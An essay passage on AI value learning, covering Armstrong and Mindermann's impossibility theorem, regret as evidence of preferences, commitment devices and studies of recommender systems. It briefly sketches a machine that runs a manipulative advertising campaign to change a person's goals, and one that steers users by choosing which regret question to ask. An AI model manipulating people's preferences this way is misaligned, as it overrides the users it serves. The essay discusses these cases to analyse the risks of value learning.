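The last three pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, use the indifferent, greedy and reversed greedy planners. All four pairs predict every action correctly, so no further observation of this person could count against any of them.

The indifferent planner also shows that any reward function fits any policy. If someone claimed that this person wants to smoke only on stopovers, that reward function paired with the indifferent planner would still predict the person's behaviour perfectly. This is the whole proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial.

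This problem is worse than the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust point out that even if people are rational softmax choosers, a learner can always fit their behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the person who smokes on 90 occasions out of 100, that gives −0.11 for smoking and −2.30 for abstaining. This reward function mixes what the person likes with where their actions lead, so it can make wrong predictions when the consequences change. Observing the person in a sufficiently different environment can then reveal the error, as in the theorem by Cao and colleagues. New environments cannot reveal the error in a degenerate pair, because the policy already covers what the person would do if cigarettes doubled in price or the coffee shop closed, and the pair reproduces all of it.

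### How much a machine could lose

Suppose a machine must decide whether to offer this person a cigarette, and rewards range from −1 to 1. The largest possible performance loss is 2, from picking an option worth −1 over one worth 1. If the machine offers the cigarette with probability q, its expected loss is 2(1 − q) when the person's reward function assigns 1 to offering and −1 to not offering, and 2q when those values are reversed. The two losses add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1, and the machine can keep it to 1 by tossing a coin.

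The same reasoning works for long sequences of decisions. A policy's losses under a reward function and under its negative add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. So whatever the machine does, its loss under one of the two is at least half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive corrupted rewards. A machine might do much better than this worst case by luck, but the person's behaviour can't rule the worst case out, because it fits both reward functions equally well.

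A machine that is uncertain which pair of goal and decision process describes a person can still do harm if it is able to change the person's behaviour. After a campaign of manipulative advertising, the person's new purchases fit two descriptions: the person is rationally pursuing a new goal, or their goal is unchanged and the machine has overridden their behaviour. Suppose the machine gives the first description a probability of only 1%, but the new goal is so easy to satisfy that the result would be worth 1,000 by that goal. By the old goal, the result is worth 5, compared with 10 if the machine does nothing. The campaign then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the machine runs the campaign.

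### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists also have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a learner could choose planners and rewards the same way. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

Suppose the simplest pair that fits the person takes a million bits to write down. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into an indifferent planner with zero reward. If those lines take 100 bits, this degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. The greedy pair and its reverse are about as short. If the sensible pair needs 1,050,000 bits because it also has to record which actions are mistakes, choosing the shortest program will rule it out.

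Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to separate a sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it.

The argument depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. They give several reasons. A sensible pair has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. People have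 also looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

These reasons show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program might contain them too. Similarly, the laws of physics are complicated but may still be the shortest description of what happens. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so if the sensible pair were 100 bits shorter than any alternative, it would be overwhelmingly more probable than each of them.

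However, a program can reproduce the person's behaviour by representing the craving and the plan as causes of action, without labelling the craving a mistake. The conjecture therefore seems plausible for people with several decision processes, although nobody has proved it.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the sensible pair could be the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations such as reversing a reward function or wrapping up a policy add little length. They call this step semi-formal because they rely on intuition to judge how little is enough. Even an ordinary language might make either the sensible pair or the reversed pair a few bits shorter if it is built around minimising a loss function, as programmers often do, instead of maximising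 a reward function.

Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each action to identify the one that earns the reward, while the indifferent planner runs it only once, so with two actions the greedy planner takes about twice as long. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would favour the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero everywhere, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone would favour the greedy one.

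People do use simplicity when they judge motives. If someone gives to charity only when others are watching and never checks whether the money helps, the simplest explanation is that they want to look generous. But anyone who reasons this way already assumes that the person is fairly good at getting what they want, and that assumption rules out the degenerate planners before explanations are compared for simplicity.

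### Which component counts?

The same relabelling is possible for a person with two decision processes, and here none of the candidates is absurd. Peysakhovich's dieter with a sophisticated automatic process acts as if maximising V₂ + ψV₁, the reflective process's value plus ψ times the automatic one's. A separate number, w, can represent how much the automatic process's rewards count towards what the dieter really values:

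true value = V₂ + wV₁

The planner then adds an extra pull of (ψ − w)V₁, so the total is V₂ + ψV₁ whatever w is. With ψ = 3, the dieter eats the donut when it is on the table. If w is 0, the donut is really worth −1 and eating it is a mistake. If w is 3, the donut is worth 2 and the kale 1, so the dieter has chosen correctly. The two snacks are equally good at w = 2, and eating the donut is a mistake only when w is lower than that. If only the automatic process counts, the donut is worth 1 and the kale 0, and the dieter's mistake is to order kale for tomorrow.

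Given the form of the model, behaviour can still reveal a good deal about the components. Delays help to separate V₁ from V₂. A learner can also use choices between menus, such as paying to keep donuts out of the house. *Temptation driven preferences* builds on earlier work showing that such choices can identify what people expect to want later.

A similar problem arises for agents who care about one another. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats each agent's reward as a mixture of its own interests and its concern for others. Even a learner that knows how altruistic each agent is can't fully separate the two unless it sees the agents in several groups. Someone who always helps a colleague may like the colleague or the work, and seeing them work with other colleagues would help show which.

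Real observers also have much less information than Armstrong and Mindermann assume. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much uncertainty observed behaviour leaves about an agent's model of the world, and therefore about what the agent might do when conditions change. More varied observation would reduce that uncertainty and could improve estimates of V₁, V₂ and ψ. It could not measure w, because no prediction about the dieter's choices depends on w.

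Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Two observers could agree on every choice the dieter has made or will make and still disagree about whether eating the donut was a mistake.

### What people assume about one another

People still judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They are about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

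They illustrate this with a poker player, also called Alice, who holds two kings and has a full house with the king and two tens on the table. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to win Bob's affection by losing to him and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

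In a follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that we could work out what a human Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as when Bob flirts with her or when she glimpses his cards. But there could be an Alice who wants Bob and behaves, in every situation, exactly like one who wants money. People dismiss this possibility because she would be unlike any human they can imagine. Armstrong hopes that a machine could use the same assumptions about humans, which would make the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

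A machine without those assumptions could badly misjudge what a person wants. In one comment on *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, aliens see profitable trades that we don't make and conclude that we don't want to be rich. Another suggests pointing out a trade to someone and seeing whether they take it. That would often work, but the aliens would first have to consider that we might not have noticed the trades.

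Agreement between people is evidence that they share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct. People also don't always agree. Almost everyone accepts that being drunk impairs judgement, but people split almost evenly over whether the diner in Evans and colleagues' last experiment preferred donuts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine that adopted people's shared assumptions would therefore do best on cases few people dispute, and would still have to choose between cultures in some other cases.

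A commenter on Armstrong's post also objects that the assumptions people use are as hard to identify as their values, since an observer would have to infer both from behaviour. Armstrong accepts that the assumptions are no easier to extract, but he thinks one set of them would help with everybody, whereas learning one person's values helps only with that person. The objection seems right about behavioural evidence, and it is one reason Armstrong looks for another kind of evidence.

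### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result is a reason for despair. Many possible assumptions lie between full rationality and simplicity alone, and a small addition to simplicity might be enough. For example, Shah and colleagues' learner worked without known rewards because it assumed near-optimal planning. Rohin Shah summed up the prospects for learning biases and rewards together as "Not without more assumptions" when he introduced Armstrong's argument to machine learning researchers.

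Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and try to get round it with labelled examples. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, they train a learner on behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it can infer rewards directly from behaviour without modelling the planner. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards a goal but never picked up the object it was supposed to move there. Machines trained on the inferred rewards got the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for machines trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the arm made no progress.

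The learner also coped with arms that reliably moved to the wrong place, including the mirror image of the correct one. Such an arm is close to a reversed planner, and a few labelled examples would be enough to show that its movements mean the opposite of what they seem to. This is good evidence that a little extra information can exclude some of the degenerate pairs.

The method seems harder to apply to smoking. Schwarzer and colleagues knew the true rewards because they came from a simulator, and they leave estimating rewards from other signals as an open problem. Someone who labels a smoker's behaviour "wanted to abstain" has already decided which process counts. The method also requires new people to behave like those in the training data, and it can't separate people who behave identically. If 70% of the labelled smokers with a particular routine wanted to quit, it can at best estimate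 a 70% chance that a new smoker with that routine wants to quit.

Even with the right normative assumption, the rest of the learner's model could be wrong. For example, a learner could correctly assume that the reflective process carries the person's values and still misjudge what those values are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no realistic behavioural model will be free of error, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology.

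### Looking inside the algorithm

Two programs can produce the same behaviour in different ways, and the theorem concerns only the behaviour. Armstrong therefore proposes looking at how the person reaches a decision. Suppose one version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. Another estimates it from how confident Bob seems and calls if it is below 0.5. If the first estimates 0.99 and the second 0.2, both call. Anyone who could read both programs would say that the first is trying to win and the second to lose.

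That reading depends on the number actually estimating her chance of winning, whatever its name in the program. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* suggests checking how the number changes with experience. If it moves in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, it is probably a prediction of who will win. If it doesn't respond, the name may be misleading. Armstrong suggests that brain scans could play a similar role for people, since they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts.

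He proposes finding the models people use to think about a situation, and the labels of "better" and "worse" that they attach to possible outcomes. Commenters doubted that neuroscientists could do this soon. Researchers would also have to work out whose labels they had found. When a smoker imagines how much a friend would enjoy a cigarette, the smoker's brain represents the friend's favourable judgement.

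Armstrong acknowledges that even a perfect scan would still require a normative assumption, because someone has to decide that these labels are the person's values. In the dieter's case, a scan might reveal V₁, V₂ and ψ directly, but it would not reveal w, which can't be inferred from behaviour either.

Internal evidence can make the remaining assumption less controversial, though. Suppose a scan showed that a smoker's craving is a forecast of pleasure, as Bernheim and Rangel believe, and that the forecast is five times too high. Most people would accept that a choice based on a false forecast is a poor guide to what someone values. If the scan instead showed a correctly informed process whose goal conflicted with the smoker's plans, the observer would have much less factual basis for choosing between the two goals.

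### Speech is behaviour too

Asking the person leaves the same ambiguity, because speaking is an action and a complete policy already includes everything the person would say in reply to every question. The indifferent planner produces the words "I wish I didn't smoke" in the same way as it produces the smoking. A greedy planner produces them because its reward function gives 1 for saying them. Under a reversed planner, they can mean that the person is delighted to smoke.

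Nobody would take these interpretations seriously in conversation, because people assume that others mostly mean what they say, at least when they have no reason to lie. That is also a normative assumption, and people apply it selectively. They would trust what a relaxed, sober smoker tells an anonymous survey more than what a nervous employee says in front of the office. Treating later regret as a sign that the earlier action was a mistake is a more specific assumption of the same kind.

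## How much does later regret reveal about what a person values?

In a 2017 post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers a learner that assumes people's feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about their rewards. This assumption is normative, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a way of discovering it.

### The sword and the iPhone

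In his example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says whether they are happy with the gift. They say "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone.

Their reward function has four numbers. The first, α, is how much more the sword is worth to them than the iPhone. The second, β, is how much more they like saying "happy" than "unhappy", whether or not it is true. The last two, γ and δ, are the extra value of saying "happy" after the sword and after the iPhone. Armstrong considers two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational, which always picks the worse option. A rational person would speak as this one does only if

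β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0

An anti-rational person would do so only if both inequalities were reversed. Neither condition involves α, because chance determined the gift. Four kinds of people therefore fit:

| Preferred gift | Planner | What the person is doing when they speak |
|---|---|---|
| Sword | Rational | Telling the truth |
| Sword | Anti-rational | Trying to lie and failing |
| iPhone | Rational | Lying successfully |
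| iPhone | Anti-rational | Trying to tell the truth and failing |

If we trust the person's regret, we must require α to be at least zero, which rules out both people who prefer the iPhone. It doesn't rule out the anti-rational sword-lover, who wants the sword and also wants to hide it, but lies badly.

Armstrong then lets the person act to raise or lower their chance of getting the sword. If they try to get it and then say they are happy, they can't be anti-rational about everything. They could still be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but that planner takes longer to describe. Simplicity alone can't identify a person's values, but it helps here. If the extra rule takes ten bits, the fully rational planner starts out about 1,000 times more probable. Repeating the experiment in different forms helps further, because most rival planners then need more exceptions.

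A smoker who says they regret smoking and then buys another packet is harder to describe. If we assume the regret is true, the learner must describe someone who is rational about most things but not about cigarettes. That description can at least include a single exception for cravings, which is much shorter than a separate exception for every cigarette.

### When do people mean it?

Armstrong asks whether this assumption defines what people want well, and answers "kinda". Someone unwrapping a present from a beloved but formal relative will probably say they like it, whatever it is. They may also be talking about something other than the gift. A learner could trust regret only in suitable contexts, but it would need a long description of those contexts. That undermines the appeal to simplicity, which relied on rejecting planners with complicated exceptions.

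Armstrong suggests asking people when regret is sincere, both their own and other people's. A learner might ask, for example, whether patients who tell a doctor they wish they didn't smoke usually mean it. The learner still has to assume that the answers are right, but people have less reason to be polite about a stranger's regret than about a present from their aunt. He also mentions looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

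A reader commenting on the post raises the case of someone who regrets every choice. That person's regret doesn't help identify mistakes, because its value as evidence depends on how much more often someone regrets mistakes than good choices. If someone regrets 60% of their mistakes and 5% of their good choices, each expression of regret multiplies the odds that the choice was a mistake by 12. If they regret 95% of their mistakes and 90% of their good choices, it multiplies the odds by only 1.06. Calculating these rates for a real person requires already knowing which of their choices were mistakes.

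### Disowning an action while doing it

Some drug users judge their action a mistake before they know how it will turn out. Bernheim and Rangel quote a description of an addict who rushed out of the house to find heroin, knowing at the time that this was disastrous. Neither politeness nor hindsight explains that judgement well. Bernheim and Rangel also report that when addicts call past use a mistake, they often mean that they would have been better off without the drug even at the time, as well as now. That is a stronger claim than ordinary morning-after regret, which people feel when the pleasure is over and only the hangover is left. These clinical descriptions don't show how common such judgements are.

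Surveys cover more people but ask simpler questions. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they would like to quit completely, according to *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults United States, 2000*, a government report reprinted by CancerNetwork. Only 41% tried to quit, and 4.7% lasted three months. The pattern was similar in 2022. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues report in *Adult Smoking Cessation* that 67.7% wanted to quit, 53.3% had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded, defined here as quitting for at least six months.

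The 41% seems better evidence than the 70%, because trying to quit means going through withdrawal, while saying yes to an interviewer takes no effort. VanFrank and colleagues also warn that people may give the answer they think is socially acceptable. Nor does a yes show how much someone wants to quit. *Associations of Cannabis Use, High-Risk Alcohol Use, and Depressive Symptomology with Motivation* analysed a 2020 survey of 7,044 daily smokers in four countries and found that only 33.1% wanted to quit "a lot". Someone who wants to quit a little may think most of their cigarettes are worth smoking.

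Regret and attempts to quit tend to go together. In the survey that Nayak and colleagues analysed, smokers who had tried to quit in the past year had 2.9 times the odds of regretting that they started smoking, after adjustment for demographic differences. The survey can't show whether regret leads to attempts or failed attempts lead to regret.

A lack of regret is also ambiguous. Nayak and colleagues describe research in which smokers ease the discomfort of acting against their beliefs by changing those beliefs, for instance by telling themselves that non-smokers get lung cancer too. A smoker who reports no regret may be content with smoking or may be avoiding thinking about the conflict.

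### Bad luck and bad decisions

People can regret a good decision because it turned out badly. Suppose someone accepts a bet with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Accepting is sensible, because they gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = $60 on average, but one time in five they lose and may wish they had refused. Another bet has a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of losing $50, for an average loss of $35. One time in ten, a person who accepts it wins and regrets nothing. A learner that counted a choice as a mistake only if the person regretted it would wrongly conclude that the first person should have refused when they lost and regretted it, and that the second was right to accept when they won.

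Armstrong warns that relying on regret alone could create a "regret-minimiser". In the first bet, a person who refuses and never hears the result has no particular loss to regret. A machine that minimised regret would therefore advise them to refuse every time, which would cost them an average of $60.

A better question is whether the person would make the same choice again knowing only what they knew then. The smoking survey's question, whether people would start again, doesn't specify how much of their later experience they may use. Still, some of the regret seems to be about the decision itself. Smokers who had started without much thought had 2.8 times the odds of regretting it. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, a study of adults' life regrets, likewise found that people regretted decisions less intensely when they felt more justified in having made them.

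The strength of regret is a poor guide to how much someone has lost. Gilovich and Medvec's *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (1994) describes an earlier experiment about two investors. Mr. Paul owns shares in company A and decides against switching to company B. Mr. George owns shares in B and switches to A. Both end up with shares in A and would have been $1,200 better off with B, yet 92% of respondents thought Mr. George would feel greater regret, because he had acted.

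### Things left undone

Over longer periods, people often regret what they didn't do. Gilovich and Medvec telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and 75% said they felt more regret about things they hadn't done than about things they had done. In another study, 77 people described 213 regrets. Excluding ten about events beyond the person's control, 63% were about failures to act. Eleven regrets were about never pursuing an interest, but nobody regretted time spent on a hobby, even one they had since dropped.

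Gilovich and Medvec also asked 32 adults to compare their most regretted action with their most regretted failure to act. For the past week, 47% regretted the failure to act more, but over their whole lives 84% did. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) reports a much smaller change in 2,600 responses from visitors to a Chicago museum. There, 42% regretted a failure to act more for the past few days, and 49% did for their whole lives. An earlier replication, listed in FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, supported the pattern in three other designs, with weaker effects, but not in this one. The direction of the change therefore seems fairly reliable, but the claim that most lifelong regrets are about inaction does not.

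Some of the explanations for this change cast doubt on old regrets. Gilovich and Medvec cite a study in which current and former Cornell students estimated how much an extra course would affect a typical term. The former students, who had graduated three and a half years earlier on average, expected less damage to their grades and social lives than current students did. Someone who once turned down extra work for good reasons may later forget how tired they were and blame themselves for being timid. People can also keep adding to the benefits they imagine would have followed if they had acted, whereas the harm done by an action is limited to what happened.

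The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. A person can think fondly of the dance classes they never took without wishing they had spent their evenings differently. Kahneman later worked with Gilovich and Medvec on *Varieties of regret*, which reports considerable common ground between their views.

### Regretting self-control

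These studies don't show which decision process produced the regretted choice, because failing to act isn't the same as acting on impulse. Kivetz and Keinan (2006) come closer to addressing that question in *Repenting Hyperopia*, where "hyperopia" means excessive farsightedness. They argue that people's regret about choosing virtue over vice grows with time.

In a longer version of the paper, Keinan and Kivetz report asking 63 travellers and park visitors to recall a choice between work and pleasure, made either the previous week or at least five years before. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 7:

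| What they had chosen | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Participants felt less guilt about pleasure when the choice was older, but felt more strongly that they had missed out. However, they picked their own examples, and the occasions people remember after five years may be unusual, such as a friend's wedding they missed because of a deadline.

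In another study, they avoided this problem by asking everyone about a university winter break. Students thinking about the break that had ended a week earlier mostly felt they should have studied, worked or saved more. Those thinking about the previous year's break mostly felt they should have enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more. Among 24 people who had graduated 40 years earlier, the regrets leaned even further towards having had too little fun.

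If reflection led people to work and impulse would have led them to take the trip, then in these cases they came to regret the reflective choice. A learner that always sided with the more restrained option would get these cases wrong. But the result doesn't extend to every kind of temptation. Keinan and Kivetz accept that longtime smokers who become seriously ill are likely to regret smoking. Students also sometimes regret studying too little. *Investigating the content and correlates of undergraduate students' academic regrets* found that low effort, persistence or performance was among the three most common regrets in a large computer science course.

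Asking about regret can also change the choice that the learner is trying to understand. Keinan and Kivetz offered 122 students a lottery with a choice of two prizes, a $30 drugstore voucher or a subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of the students first asked which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those asked about the next day and 40% of those not asked about regret. A machine that asked users to imagine looking back from old age would get different answers from one that asked about tomorrow morning, so it could steer users towards either option by choosing which question to ask.

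### Paying to remove an option

People sometimes take steps to prevent a choice they expect to make. Suppose a smoker pays $10 in the evening for a box that locks up their cigarettes until noon. Someone who expected to abstain anyway would have no use for the box. The payment therefore suggests that the smoker expects to smoke before noon if the cigarettes aren't locked up, and that in the evening they think preventing this is worth at least $10. The smoker makes this judgement beforehand, so hindsight can't have influenced it.

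A commitment still doesn't show whether the evening or the morning preference is the better guide, since people also commit themselves to indulgence. Keinan and Kivetz describe earlier research in which some consumers chose a luxury as a reward over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would otherwise spend the money on necessities.

Commitments can also be mistakes. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, studied 1,248 members of an American gym. Members chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, so its only possible advantage was to motivate members to visit. It was chosen by 64% when the target was 8 visits, 49% at 12 visits and 32% at 16.

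Members could also choose to receive $80 only if they visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these offers, and about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. It is hard to see how both could be strategies for self-control. Carrera and colleagues found that neither mixing up the offers nor inattention explained the result. They conclude that people judge the value of such offers with a lot of error.

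Errors in valuing the contracts could produce this pattern. Suppose someone has no self-control problem, and the risk of missing a target makes a contract worth $10 less to them than the unconditional payment. If their estimate of that difference can be off by up to $20 in either direction, with every error equally likely, they will take the contract a quarter of the time. They could take the opposite contract for the same reason, and people who make larger errors will more often take both.

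Carrera and colleagues measured the demand for self-control in another way. A member who expects to visit 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. A member who would pay more than that seems to value the extra visits the money would encourage. On average, members valued each extra visit at $1.78 to $3.00, so many of them were at least partly aware of a self-control problem. But members who valued extra visits more were no more likely to take the contracts.

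Some members were shown their past attendance and told that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits. This made them value additional visits more but take fewer contracts to go more often, presumably because they saw that they might miss the target and lose $80. In a random test, the contracts' 12-visit condition raised attendance by about 3.5 visits. Even so, Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts were worse off by the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average, partly because many missed the target.

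A learner should therefore be cautious about inferring values from a single commitment that risks little. The locked clinics that some addicts enter are stronger evidence, because weeks of confinement are a much greater sacrifice than a possible loss of $80. Misjudging an offer is less likely to lead someone to accept confinement, and few people would also pay for a clinic that made them take more drugs.

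### When regret, knowledge and effort agree

A learner could ask a person about the same choice the next day, a month later and a year later, in private and in different moods, and give more weight to regret that persists. If the answers reverse, as they might when a student looks back on a winter break, the learner would do better to stay uncertain about what the person values than to assume the latest answer is right.

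An observer can also check whether the person still feels the regret when reminded of the relevant facts. Someone who lost a good bet may stop regretting it when reminded of the odds. Someone who regrets refusing a job abroad may feel differently after their old diary reminds them that their father was ill that year. A smoker who already knows the risks and remembers what they enjoyed about smoking is less likely to be basing their regret on a mistaken view of the choice.

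Attempts to change add to the evidence from regret. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to two explanations of the person who smoked on 90 of 100 occasions: they are an enthusiast, or they are a would-be quitter with cravings. If 80% of would-be quitters and 20% of enthusiasts express regret in a private survey, an expression of regret raises the odds that this person wants to quit from even to 4 to 1. Suppose 50% of would-be quitters and 5% of enthusiasts make a serious attempt to quit in a given year, whatever they said in the survey. An attempt then raises the odds to 40 to 1, while a year without one lowers them only to about 2 to 1, because many would-be quitters don't try. Asking the same survey question ten times would add much less than ten different pieces of evidence, since someone who expresses regret once out of politeness will probably do it again.

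The learner can't get these percentages from behaviour alone, because of the impossibility theorem. It could get them from people's answers to Armstrong's general questions about when regret is sincere, if it assumes those answers are right. Even then, 40 to 1 measures how strong the evidence is that the person wants to quit, not how much they want to. The person may also consider some cigarettes worth smoking, such as one at a yearly reunion.

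The same evidence can count against self-restraint. Suppose someone has regretted their cancelled holidays for ten years, remembers exactly why they cancelled them, and has started buying non-refundable tickets to make cancelling harder. A learner that treats the smoker's regret as evidence of what the smoker values has the same grounds for concluding that this person should have gone.

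## Do people do better when systems learn from reflective judgements?

A system that learns from considered ratings, commitments or regret may infer a person's values better than one that learns from clicks. Several teams have run experiments to test whether this makes people better off. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for trying this approach, arguing that predicting what someone will do is a different task from inferring the mental state behind it.

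They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it, so the milk never runs out. The owner can't resist Doritos and limits them by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more, until the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to. This could happen even if the pantry predicted the owner's eating perfectly. The small bags were good evidence of what the owner wanted, much like an addict's stay in a locked clinic, but the pantry treats them as a sign that it should order more.

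Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem and compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs to know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, and more echoes can't replace that knowledge. Similarly, more data on clicks improves forecasts of clicks, but it can't replace knowledge of how people's preferences lead to clicks. The problem also affects programs that imitate experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no program trained on radiologists' diagnoses that took their tiredness into account.

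They concede that nobody can measure true preferences, and use the term to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Given this assumption, even a partial correction can help. For example, people tend to click on the top search result because it is at the top. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking eye movements. Search engines then improved their rankings by correcting for it, without understanding much else about searchers' thinking.

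### Rushed choices

If automatic choices are poor evidence of what people want, an algorithm trained on hurried choices should do worse than one trained on unhurried ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this for one kind of error, favouritism towards people of one's own race or gender. They asked 981 people to choose four films from 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

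Participants chose about 18% of the films recommended by people unlike themselves. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender was like them, and hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking program on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The program trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by people like the participant 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

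Ranking can turn a slight preference into a large difference in position. Suppose two films are equally appealing, but people choose one 19% of the time and the other 18% because of the names attached. A program that sorts films by their chance of being chosen will always put the first one on top.

It can do the same with a chance difference, which makes a second experiment, on 753 white men, harder to interpret. The men favoured their own group by 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 when hurried, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The programs trained on their choices still ranked own-group films higher, by 1.9 places when the choices were unhurried and 3.3 when they were hurried. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But the hurried men showed slightly less favouritism, so it is hard to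 see why the program trained on their choices should have shown more. The laboratory evidence that hurry matters comes mostly from the first experiment.

Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook, recording the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 American users and asking how much each user wanted to see the posts that came from people. The feed placed posts from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts from others. In India, where the study compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the difference was 1.11 places. The users' ratings showed hardly any such favouritism. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people said they considered more carefully than posts, also showed hardly any. The American data rule out an advantage of more than 0.19 places in these suggestions.

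This fits the theory, but the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways, and the survey questions differed too. For suggested friends, users rated how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted to connect with them.

Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of post attract more engagement than people think they deserve, and correct the ranking for everyone. Without a survey, it could compare more automatic behaviours with less automatic ones. Suppose own-group posts have a 6-point advantage in how often people pause over them and a 4-point advantage in how often they comment, and that pausing scores 0.9 for automaticity and commenting 0.6. A straight line through these points reaches zero advantage at zero automaticity, which implies that users have no considered preference for their own group. But if the relationship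 flattens out below 0.6, some of the advantage is a real preference, and the correction would remove it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that data on the observed behaviours can't show which is true. A platform would need a mathematical model of automatic behaviour, and psychologists have built few such models.

### What people say they want to see

A platform can avoid this extrapolation by asking users about the content itself. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. It collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

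Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm selected to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Across all topics, the tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what users wanted in general but a misleading one for politics, where anger was by far the main emotion the algorithm amplified.

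Milli and colleagues then assembled a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. On Facebook, by contrast, considered ratings had favoured a more mixed feed than the algorithm provided. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike favouring one's own race. If so, a system that learns from reflection will serve that preference too. A variant of the third feed that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided the problem, but it added a social goal that wasn't in the users' ratings.

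Nobody used the third feed, and it drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform with thousands to choose from might find civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome.

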